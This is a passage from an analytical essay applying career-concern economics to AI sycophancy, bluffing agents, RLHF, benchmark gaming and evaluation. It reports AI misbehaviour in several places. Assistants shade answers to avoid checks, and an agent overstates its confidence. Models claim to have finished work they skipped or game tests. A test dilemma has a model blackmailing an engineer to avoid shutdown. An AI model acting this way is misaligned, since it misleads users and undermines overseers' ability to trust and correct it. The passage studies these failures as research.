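The workers whose reliance on the algorithm Almog hid from the specialist were in a similar position, and they were more accurate than the others. But secrecy may be hard to maintain in an ordinary company. Weitzner notes that other employees usually develop the algorithm and need to see its output, and that the manager will be tempted to look at it later to find out who is skilled.

The company could instead ask for the worker's forecast before showing her the recommendation. She would then have no reason to misreport her signal, but she could not benefit from the algorithm, and only 70 per cent of forecasts would be right. A long-term wage that did not depend on performance would also remove the motive to override, but it might attract mainly unskilled workers, and skilled ones could leave for better offers.

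The evaluator may see more than the recommendation and the forecast. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies decision-makers who record their own analysis before they see the AI's. In the main example, a doctor reading a scan makes a first diagnosis, sees the AI's recommendation and then makes a final diagnosis. If her first diagnosis differs from the AI's, the AI may have detected something she missed, or both may have seen the same features and interpreted them differently.

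In this model, skilled and unskilled doctors are equally likely to miss things, so correcting an oversight doesn't harm a doctor's reputation. Skilled doctors are better only at interpretation, which they never get wrong. A doctor who changed her mind about an interpretation would therefore reveal that she was unskilled.

Suppose a scan shows one worrying feature and one reassuring one, and only one of them matters. The doctor and the AI both see the two features clearly but disagree about which one matters. An unskilled doctor picks the right feature 60 per cent of the time and the AI 70 per cent. If nothing else favours either answer, the AI is right in 61 per cent of such disagreements, so an unskilled doctor should switch to the AI's diagnosis. But if the evaluator sees everything, the doctor keeps her own diagnosis to avoid revealing her lack of skill, and she is right in only 39 per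 cent of these disagreements.

Li and colleagues prove that final diagnoses can be more accurate if the evaluator sees only those diagnoses, because he then cannot tell whether the doctor changed her mind. Their result requires that the feature that matters and the one that does not are equally likely to look worrying. They also assume that skilled doctors make the best decisions they can, and that if several equilibria are possible, unskilled doctors settle on the one that reduces accuracy the least.

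If the evaluator has to see the recommendation, hiding the AI's reasons from the doctor can help instead. A doctor who does not know why the AI disagrees has to consider that she may have missed something. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions, even a skilled doctor then accepts a recommendation to change a negative diagnosis to a positive one, so an unskilled doctor can accept it without revealing her lack of skill.

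Hiding the reasons also has a drawback, because a skilled doctor who could see them would sometimes know to reject the recommendation. Li and colleagues prove that hiding the reasons still improves accuracy overall if skilled doctors are rare enough. Without career concerns, doctors would do at least as well if they could see the reasons.

Telling the evaluator the correct diagnosis afterwards can also encourage unskilled doctors to accept good advice, because those who reject it are wrong more often. But it makes no difference to doctors who care about little except their reputations. They keep imitating skilled doctors even when this makes them less accurate.

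## AI assistants whose answers are checked more when they surprise

The workers in Almog's experiment used AI less because they cared how it would look. A company that sells an AI assistant has a similar concern, because users judge the assistant's reliability by its answers. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Xiaoyu Cheng and Pëllumb Reshidi use this motive to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they already believe. They show that a company could want a sycophantic assistant even if the company gained nothing from agreement itself, as long as users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. Researchers usually attribute sycophancy instead to training that rewards agreement.

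### A user who does not know how able the assistant is

Suppose a business owner asks an assistant what it will cost to settle a lawsuit. His prior belief about the true cost *w* is normally distributed, with a mean of $500,000 and a standard deviation of $100,000. The assistant's developer has advertised how well it does at graduate-level mathematics, but he does not know whether it is as good at law.

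The assistant studies the question and receives a signal *s*. Its ability *t* is now the share of the variation in the right answer that its signal can explain. By Bayes' rule,

best estimate = user's expectation + *t* × (*s* − user's expectation)

In the paper's numerical example, the assistant's ability on the user's topic is 0.3 and the advertised ability, *T*, is 0.97. If the signal is $700,000, the assistant's best estimate is $560,000. An assistant with the advertised ability would answer $694,000, so a bold answer is a sign of ability.

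Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the assistant's own best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away. Here $530,000 would be sycophantic and $600,000 exaggerated. By this definition, a sycophantic answer can still move the user in the right direction. This may help to explain why *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which they cite, found that AI advice made people's choices less polarised on average even though the advice was measurably sycophantic.

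### What each answer costs the company

The company commits in advance to a reporting policy, a rule that turns the assistant's best estimate into its answer *d*. The user knows the policy but not whether he has the weaker assistant or one as able as advertised, which would report its best estimate. After reading the answer, he may check it, which reveals *w*. He then updates the odds that the assistant is as able as advertised.

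The company wants the logarithm of these odds to be as high as possible on average. Cheng and Reshidi choose logarithms because the evidence from successive answers then adds up, and they assume that a user leaves once the evidence against the assistant is strong enough. They prove that the weaker assistant's average loss per answer has three parts. With amounts in units of $100,000 and *x* for the assistant's best estimate,

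loss = *K* + *D* × average of Pr(check) + average of [Pr(check) × (*d* − *x*)²] / [2(1 − *T*)]

- *K* measures how differently the two assistants' answers spread out. A weak assistant's honest answers cluster around what users expect, so an unsurprising answer counts against it even if nobody checks.
- *D* is the average loss from a check on an honest answer. A weaker assistant tends to miss by more, whatever its policy. In the example *D* is 9.6, though a few very bad misses account for much of that. The median check cuts the odds by a factor of about 33.
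- The last part is the cost of distortion. If the company moves an answer away from the assistant's best estimate, the answer will on average miss by more, and a check will show it.

The table shows the three parts when users check a quarter of all answers. "Stretching" an estimate by 1.19 means multiplying its distance from the user's expectation by 1.19.

| Policy | Answers spread differently | Checks on honest answers | Distortion | Total loss |
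|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.241 | 2.398 | 0 | 2.639 |
| Stretch by 1.19 | 0.132 | 2.398 | 0.045 | 2.575 |
| Stretch by 1.80 | 0 | 2.398 | 0.796 | 3.194 |

### When users check all answers equally often

Under uniform checking the second part is the same for every policy, so the company weighs only the first against the third. Cheng and Reshidi prove in their Theorem 1 that the best policy stretches every estimate by the same factor *f*, which is always greater than 1. If users check a share *c* of answers, the factor solves

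1/*f* − (*t*/*T*)*f* = *c* × [*t*/(1 − *T*)] × (*f* − 1)

The left side is how much a little more stretching reduces the first part of the loss, and the right side is how much it increases the third part.

| Share of answers users check | Stretch factor | Answer when the best estimate is $560,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | $608,000 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | $571,000 |
| All | 1.06 | $564,000 |

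Without checks, the company stretches the weaker assistant's answers until they spread out exactly as an able assistant's would, and the user can learn nothing from them. Checks reduce the exaggeration but never remove it. At a factor of 1 (no stretching), the right side is zero and the left side is 0.69, so the company always gains on balance from stretching the answers at least a little.

The gain is small, however. When users check a quarter of answers, exaggeration improves the odds after each answer by about 7 per cent on average. The first check comes, on average, with the fourth answer, and typically lowers the odds by far more than that. In this example, the company's best policy barely delays the user finding out.

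### When surprising answers get more checks

Now suppose the user accepts an answer that matches what he expected and is more likely to check one that does not. In the paper's example, he expects $500,000 and never checks an answer of exactly that amount. He checks 15 per cent of answers that are $30,000 away from it and 23 per cent of those $50,000 away, and the rate then levels off at 25 per cent.

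Unsurprising answers now have an advantage, because users are much less likely to check them. To account for this, Cheng and Reshidi combine the first two parts of the loss into one. The company still tries to match an able assistant's answers, but it scales down each answer's frequency according to how likely users are to check it. An answer with a 25 per cent chance of being checked counts for about one eleventh as much as one that users never check.

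This reverses the direction of the distortion near the user's expectation. An able assistant would give answers very close to $500,000 only 0.56 times as often as the weaker one does when honest, but after the adjustment the company wants them about 2.4 times as often.

Theorem 2 in the paper states that if the adjustment is strong enough to make answers near the user's view more common than they would be under honest reporting, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some estimates. In the example, the company's best policy is sycophantic for about 85 per cent of estimates, those within roughly $77,000 of what the user expects. If the assistant's estimate is $560,000, the business owner hears a figure below it. If the estimate is $600,000, he hears a figure above it, because the chance of a check no longer rises that far from his expectation and the company again gains by exaggerating.

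Under Theorem 3, for any given range of estimates over which checking rises with surprise, a high enough advertised ability makes every optimal policy sycophantic across the whole range. The company then cares almost entirely about the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared miss that a check would reveal. Checking rises with surprise if, for example, the user checks 20 per cent of answers that match his expectation, and one percentage point more for every $10,000 by which an answer differs from it.

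| Answer when the best estimate is $560,000 | Chance of a check | Average squared miss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $560,000 | 26.0% | 0.700 | 0.182 |
| $545,000 | 24.5% | 0.723 | 0.177 |
| $520,000 | 22.0% | 0.860 | 0.189 |

Moving the answer $15,000 toward the user's expectation noticeably lowers the chance of a check and increases the expected error only slightly. If the answer moves $40,000, the added error outweighs the benefit of fewer checks. In the paper's own example, the user never checks answers that match his expectation. The proof implies that in this case, as the advertised ability approaches 1, the best policy approaches telling every user exactly what he already thinks.

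### How close checking can come to producing honest answers

Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting is never optimal, however users check. A small distortion adds almost nothing to the third part of the loss, so honesty could be optimal only if the incentive to avoid checks exactly cancelled the incentive to imitate an able assistant at every possible answer. No checking rule can achieve this, because the chance of a check cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the ratio of how often an able assistant gives an answer to how often an honest weaker one does keeps growing as the answer moves further from the user's expectation. The ratio is about 56 for an answer $200,000 away and more than 17,000 for one $300,000 away.

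Yet their formulas also imply that a checking rule can almost eliminate the company's gain from departing from honesty. Suppose the user's chance of checking grows with the square of the surprise, from zero for an expected answer to 12 per cent for one $100,000 away and 48 per cent for one $200,000 away. The two motives then cancel exactly for answers up to about $289,000 from the expected one. An assistant with an ability of 0.3 would almost never produce an estimate further away than that, so the company would gain practically nothing from dishonesty. Users would need to check fewer than 4 per cent of the assistant's answers.

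The company gains by shading answers towards the user's expectation if checking rises faster than this, and by exaggerating if it rises more slowly. In the paper's example, checking rises about 20 times as fast near the user's expectation. The right rate is difficult for the user to set because it depends on the ability he is trying to discover. If the weaker assistant's ability were 0.6 instead of 0.3, he should check only 6.5 per cent of answers that are $100,000 from his expectation.

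### Which topics should produce the most sycophancy

For a given advertised ability and pattern of checking, sycophancy disappears when the assistant is very weak on a topic or almost as good as advertised. A very weak assistant's honest estimates all lie close to the user's expectation. If the company left them there, the answers alone would reveal the assistant's weakness, so the company moves them further from the expectation.

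When the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, both motives weaken, but the motive to avoid checks weakens faster. If *T* is 0.97 and *t* rises from 0.96 to 0.965, the gap between them and the incentive to imitate both halve, but the average loss from a check falls by almost three quarters, so the little distortion that remains is exaggeration.

A larger gap between advertised and actual ability can therefore mean more sycophancy or less. Advertising a higher ability eventually spreads sycophancy to all the estimates for which checking rises with surprise, while lowering actual ability far enough removes it. Cheng and Reshidi also find that, if the advertised ability is high enough, the assistant shades its answers further on topics where its remaining uncertainty is large relative to the usual spread of its estimates. That ratio is (1 − *t*)/*t*, which is larger where the assistant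 is weaker. The two results are consistent because, in the second, the topics are fixed before the advertised ability is raised as high as necessary. Together, though, they make it hard to predict which of two real topics will have worse sycophancy.

They motivate the comparison with data from *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), which tested 22 AI systems on 1,302 multiple-choice questions and then repeated each question with a wrong answer endorsed by a user claiming expertise. The systems reportedly adopted the wrong answer 94 per cent of the time in international law, where their accuracy without the user's claim was 85 per cent, and 43 per cent of the time in elementary mathematics. GPT-5 adopted it only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4, so the topic figures cannot describe the best systems tested.

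The theory was meant to explain differences of this kind, but these differences do not test it. Multiple-choice answers provide no measure of distance from the user's view, and Celebi and colleagues did not measure how users check answers in each field. An assistant might also reasonably give more weight to a lawyer's opinion about law than to anyone's opinion about simple arithmetic.

### Whether users check in the way the theory needs

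Cheng and Reshidi take the pattern of checking as given and show in an appendix that it is not always rational. If answers are honest, a surprising answer probably comes from an able assistant, so it leaves the user with less doubt. In the example, if the user starts with even odds that the assistant is able, his remaining variance is 0.46 after an answer that matches his expectation, 0.27 after one that is $100,000 away and 0.04 after one that is $200,000 away. If he cared only about the accuracy of his estimate, he should check surprising answers less.

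Checking surprising answers more makes sense only if mistakes in them matter more. With these numbers, a mistake in an answer $200,000 away from what he expected would have to matter more than 11 times as much as a mistake in an expected one. This is possible if, for example, his superiors blame him for an error only when he departs from the status quo.

Surveys show that people choose which answers to check, but not how they choose. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots. Only 14 people said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. When asked what made them double-check, 39 per cent mentioned important or high-stakes subjects. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked only when something seemed obviously false. High stakes could lead users to check every answer on a topic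 more often, which in the theory would reduce exaggeration without causing sycophancy.

People checked more uniformly in an experiment that recorded their browsing. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Of these people, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference.

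In the theory, if some people always check and others never do, the effect is the same as if everyone checked at the average rate, so these users would give a company a reason to exaggerate. But the questions were obscure, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror, so few participants can have had a firm expectation for the chatbot to contradict. Yazan and colleagues did not measure surprise, though they cite research in which people failed to check results that confirmed their beliefs.

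### How much depends on the company's side of the model

The seemingly strong assumption that the company commits to its policy matters little under uniform checking. In the example with a quarter of answers checked, a company that could secretly change an answer after the user had formed his beliefs would still choose a factor of 1.19.

The user's knowledge of the policy matters more. If he wrongly expected the weaker assistant to be honest, the company would stretch by 1.41 instead, and with no checks it would exaggerate without limit. Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts, who know their ability, are also tempted to exaggerate when the evaluator expects honest estimates.

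The choice of log odds matters most for Theorem 3. On this measure, a fall in the odds from one in a thousand to one in a million is as bad for the company as a fall from even to one in a thousand, though a real user would have left long before the odds reached one in a million. As the advertised ability approaches 1, the loss in log odds from a check grows without limit and eventually outweighs the wish to imitate an able assistant. If the company cared about the probability instead, it could lose no more from a check than the reputation it had. With no checks, the best stretch would still be 1.80, because that stretch makes the two assistants indistinguishable on any measure.

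The model also assumes that an assistant as able as advertised is honest. A company with such an assistant might exaggerate too, so that a weaker one could not pass for it, and users would then judge by a different standard. The model further assumes that the company knows which topics its assistant is weak on. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasters who do not know their own ability stay too close to the prior, so an assistant in that position might look sycophantic even under uniform checking.

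### Assistants that say how confident they are

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a company that cannot commit and earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to its AI agent. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user is unsure of the agent's ability and honesty. He can delegate the task or do it himself, and he learns how well the agent performs only if he delegates.

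Honest reporting is not an equilibrium here either. If the user believed every report was honest, he would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could claim confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

How often the agent bluffs depends on how much it would lose by failing. Suppose it has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at a hard task, and one failure would lose the user's trust. Bluffing earns a fee now but has an 85 per cent chance of losing the next one. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task if the present fee is worth more to it than 85 per cent of the next, and on only some of them otherwise. It would also bluff on every hard task if its reputation could survive a failure.

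In Arghal and colleagues' model, it is the bold report that leads to a check, as with surprising answers in Cheng and Reshidi's model. An agent could avoid exposure by sounding unsure, but it would then lose the fee. They prove that the agent understates its chances in equilibrium only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. A direct reward for being used can thus outweigh the wish to avoid scrutiny, which alone produces sycophancy in Cheng and Reshidi's model.

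They also had a large language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. It bluffed 72 per cent of the time in cases where the theory predicted it would always bluff, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. If users took these reports at face value, they would lose 68 per cent of what they could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Users who knew how the agent behaved would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information they needed.

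When the model had to judge its own chances on real mathematics questions, it was overconfident even before the game began, with an average confidence of 82 per cent and an accuracy of 73 per cent. The game doubled that gap. This is evidence that a language model will distort its reports when its instructions give it a reason to, but not that companies train assistants to do so. The overconfidence outside the game also casts doubt on the assumption that an assistant knows where it is weak.

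### Telling a fear of checks from a reward for agreement

If an assistant is rewarded for agreement, its answers should move towards what the user expects, however far apart the two start. Cheng and Reshidi predict that answers will move towards the user's expectation where checking rises with surprise, but will be exaggerated away from it where checking levels off. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking numerical questions, obtaining the assistant's own estimate, telling it what the user expects, and varying the distance between the two numbers. A reward for agreement would be a poor explanation for answers that moved away from the user's expectation at large distances.

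The user's expectation may be useful evidence, though, and an assistant should then move towards it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) account for this by asking a model for the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires and calculating what it should conclude from them. They also compare its responses to the same opinion from the user and from a third party. On questions about morality, cultural norms and how conversations would end, models shifted further for the user. The same method could measure distortion at different distances from the user's view.

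A more direct test would vary how answers are checked. Researchers could train two otherwise identical assistants with graders who give no credit for agreement. The first assistant's graders would check answers at random, and the second's would check surprising answers more often. Cheng and Reshidi's theory predicts that the first assistant will exaggerate and the second will shift its answers towards what the graders expect. If sycophancy came only from rewards for agreement, neither assistant should become sycophantic.

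A third explanation, which also needs to be ruled out, is that language models give too much weight to almost any claim in a conversation, whoever makes it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. Four recent models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. This counts against the models flattering the user in the moment. It doesn't rule out a reward for agreement or a policy designed to avoid checks, because either could shape an assistant's habits before the conversation starts.

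Another of their results fits both explanations less well. When the user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. An assistant trained to please the user, or to avoid his checks, should lean towards the user's view unless it expects the source to persuade him too.

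## How far the models apply to AI systems trained on evaluators' judgments

The company in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* chooses a rule that determines how its assistant answers. Real developers have less direct control. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

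Training an assistant on evaluators' judgments produces something like career concerns, because the assistant's behaviour comes to depend on how people judge it. But career-concern models fit a developer's decision to release an assistant better than they fit the training.

| Part of a career-concern model | During training | When a developer decides on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The reward model, a fixed scoring rule | The developer's staff, and later its customers |
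| Observed behaviour | Single answers | Test results and the reactions of early users |
| Reputation | None, since each answer gets its own score | Beliefs about how good the assistant is |
| Self-knowledge | Not required | The developer usually knows more than its customers |
| Commitment | Automatic while the scoring rule stays the same | Weak, since the developer can change its mind after seeing the results |

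### What a fixed scoring rule leaves out

A reward model is like the bounty on cobras in that the reward stays the same as behaviour changes. If it gives agreeable answers an extra point, it still gives them that point when nine in ten answers are agreeable. The manager in Weitzner's model, by contrast, is less impressed by an override when more unskilled workers override the algorithm.

Taking the same amount off every score, much as Holmström's employer discounts for effort, would not help, because training depends on how the scores of different answers to the same question compare.

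Retraining the reward model most closely resembles moving to a new equilibrium. The developer collects fresh comparisons of the new assistant's answers and refits the scoring rule, much as Frankel and Kartik's evaluator re-estimates his weight after people have started gaming. But their evaluator learns each person's true quality from the new data, while a developer who asks the same kind of people the same kind of question learns only what those people prefer. If the people asked have not noticed the flattery, or like it, the new reward model will score it as highly as the old one did.

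Training makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well, whether or not the model represents the fact that someone is judging it. The model can therefore come to behave similarly to Levy's judge, who works out how a ruling will look, even if it has no desire to impress anyone.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) offer a different economic account, in which the AI system has mistaken beliefs about its feedback. Their assistant cannot tell approval from accuracy, so it treats a user's approval as evidence that agreeing was correct. Agreeing then produces more of the same evidence. They prove that such an assistant can settle into sycophancy or swing between sycophancy and honesty. In experiments on six model families, they found good behaviour only within narrow ranges of rewards. In the career-concern models, by contrast, everyone's beliefs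 are correct in equilibrium and distortion still persists. Preference training can produce sycophancy even if neither assumption about beliefs holds.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider questions in which the user has revealed a false belief, so that an answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*β* × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The strength of training, *β*, determines how far the assistant can move from its starting behaviour. If a share *p* of answers agreed before training, the share afterwards is

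*p* × *M*(agree) / [*p* × *M*(agree) + (1 − *p*) × *M*(correct)]

where *M* is the average of exp(*β* × score) among answers of each kind. This table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| Scores | Agreeing answers before training | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing always scores 1 point more | 20% | 22% | 40% | 65% |
| Agreeing always scores 1 point less | 20% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
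| Agreeing always scores 1 point more | 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Correcting scores 1; agreeing usually scores 0, but 4 in one case out of ten | 20% | 19% | 37% | 91% |

In the third row, the model almost always corrects the user before training, so there is little agreement to amplify. The last row is more worrying for a developer. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and light training makes them slightly rarer, but strong training makes them dominant because it concentrates on the few that score very highly. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect strong training to make agreeing answers rarer.

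A reward model is trained on raters' comparisons of answers. Under the standard statistical model of these comparisons, it gives higher average scores to answers that agree with the user if the raters' log odds of choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs, are positive. Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time against nine correcting answers in ten, but only 1 per cent of the time against the tenth, which is unusually good. They choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are negative, so the reward model gives correcting answers the higher average score.

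Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction of it. They added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. On those questions, training an assistant with these reward models would have taught it to repeat the user's error.

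Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Since the same kind of scoring both sorted the questions and picked the answers, this mainly confirms that the preference carries over to answers from a different model. It does not show how much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants comes from that preference. The model was also more sycophantic after full preference training than before it, as the theory predicts.

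They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because people tend to prefer answers that share their mistaken beliefs. Prendergast's manager creates the same problem by rewarding workers for matching his own opinion. If so, using separate raters should help, but they did not test this.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the first row of the table, a penalty of exactly 1 point would keep agreement at 20 per cent however strong the training. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty resembles Frankel and Kartik's commitment to underweight gamed data, but this commitment is easier to keep because the developer can write it into the scoring rule. However, the developer has to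 know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably. An assistant trained against a poor detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

### The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

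The reward explains how the behaviour could have arisen, but OpenAI also had a chance to stop it before release. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the new version based on users' reactions.

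Those reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. If users give more thumbs-up to an assistant that agrees with them, training on their ratings will teach it to agree, and a trial that asks whether users like it will approve the result because of the same bias. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Apart from whatever the standard tests covered, the testers' doubts were the only evidence that did not come from the measures the update had improved.

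This is the company's own early assessment, and the company published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers look good.

### When the developer is the one with a reputation

Customers can rarely evaluate a new model themselves before they buy, so they look at published test results. The developer knows how customers will read these results and can choose what to train for. The developer therefore fits the role of Levy's judge better than the model does.

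In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a developer who wants a high test score and an evaluator who wants the AI model to be useful for all the tasks people need it for. The evaluator has tests for only some of those tasks. If he publishes a fixed list of tests, the developer has no reason to work on tasks the list doesn't cover.

Suppose ten tasks matter equally, the evaluator can test four, and the developer has 10 units of effort to divide. Let performance on each task be the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluator announces which four tasks it will test, the developer puts 2.5 units into each of them. The test score is then 1.58, but average performance across all ten tasks is only 0.63. If the developer spread the effort evenly, both figures would be 1. Announcing the tasks raises the test score by 58 per cent and lowers average performance by 37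 per cent, even though nobody has cheated and every score is accurate.

Truong and colleagues suggest testing one task at random and keeping the list secret. If the developer thinks any of the ten might come up, its best response is to spread its effort evenly, even though the evaluator can still test only four. But a developer who guessed the four tasks would go back to concentrating on them.

Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because each round of testing reveals something about what the evaluator tends to test. Testing fewer tasks at a time reveals less per round but makes the scores noisier. With one task instead of five, the variance of the score is about five times as large. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can restore the incentive in the long run by continually adding tasks that the earlier tests missed. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind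 is not enough. Their evidence comes from proofs and a partly simulated experiment, so it does not show how real developers respond.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that shows what can happen to a test when a developer trains on cases that resemble it. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

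| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as the row above |

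Training on dilemmas like those in the test greatly improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The advice examples looked much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, but the model trained on them did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour.

The same thing happened outside the experiment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

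The result is a case of Goodhart's law in which no one was trying to deceive an evaluator. A low rate of misbehaviour on the test had been a useful sign of a well-behaved model, and training on cases similar to the test made it a less reliable sign. However, the comparison comes from one company's audits of its own models, and the sets of examples differed in amount of text and quality as well as in resemblance to the test. Content also mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1 to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the company's principles.

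The researchers also tried selecting the best examples with a reward model, the preference model from their RLHF training, but the resulting model did worse than the 15 per cent in the table. They think the preference model had not learned what good behaviour looks like in such dilemmas.

Outside such tests, the evidence is less systematic. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often claimed to have finished when they had skipped parts of the work, usually the parts that were hardest to check. Some runs that cheated achieved less but looked better to an AI reviewer. The models also responded more readily to a human user's doubts than to a reviewer's. The author blames training that rewarded work for looking successful, and suspects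 the behaviour comes more from learned habits than from deliberate deception.

The author found more misbehaviour than expected from Anthropic's own reports on these models, and thinks the company may have fitted the models too closely to its own measures. But the author also used the models in unusual ways, so the difference does not show that the measures were at fault. The author sees a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems will be much less serious within a year, but expects similar ones to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

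### Scoring answers against past decisions

Instead of using human ratings, developers often score an AI system on how well its answers agree with reference answers, such as past court rulings or solutions that people wrote earlier. The system can only lower its score by contradicting a reference answer, whereas the judge in Levy's model can gain by contradicting past rulings.

Suppose a system is scored against a record that is right 80 per cent of the time. A system that always gave the right answer would score 80 per cent, and one that reproduced the record, mistakes included, would score 100. If the mistakes are random and the system cannot see or remember the record, its best guess at the recorded answer is still the right answer. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, the system can learn the pattern in training and score higher.

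Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much wrong reference answers harm training in mathematics. Earlier researchers had reported that a model learned almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. With these removed, a model trained on the wrong answers was 8 to 10 per cent less accurate than one trained on correct answers, and no more accurate than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Its reward on the wrong answers still went up. Those answers had come from the same base model, so they contained the kind of mistakes it already tended to make.

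Mistakes in real data do similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 items from a widely used collection of database questions and found errors in 372 of the answers. Models trained on the original answers were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error: rewarding a wrong answer and failing to reward a right one. The two matter in combination, because training can favour right answers only if they are more likely than wrong ones to earn the reward.

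A reference can also be correct but too narrow. SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI systems can fix software faults, using tests based on how people fixed them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about one in six of all problems in the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

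Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these problems required a setting that it never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's published history. The model got credit for knowing what the original programmers had done, and someone who solved the problem from scratch would not have received that credit.

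### What AI systems do with legal precedent

Court records raise both difficulties. Systems that predict criminal verdicts usually learn from judges' accounts of the facts in written judgments. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) points out that these accounts often favour a guilty verdict, and that systems trained on them inherit the prosecution's perspective. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the judges' surnames alone helped to predict rulings. A system can therefore score well partly by using the judge's identity, which should not affect the ruling.

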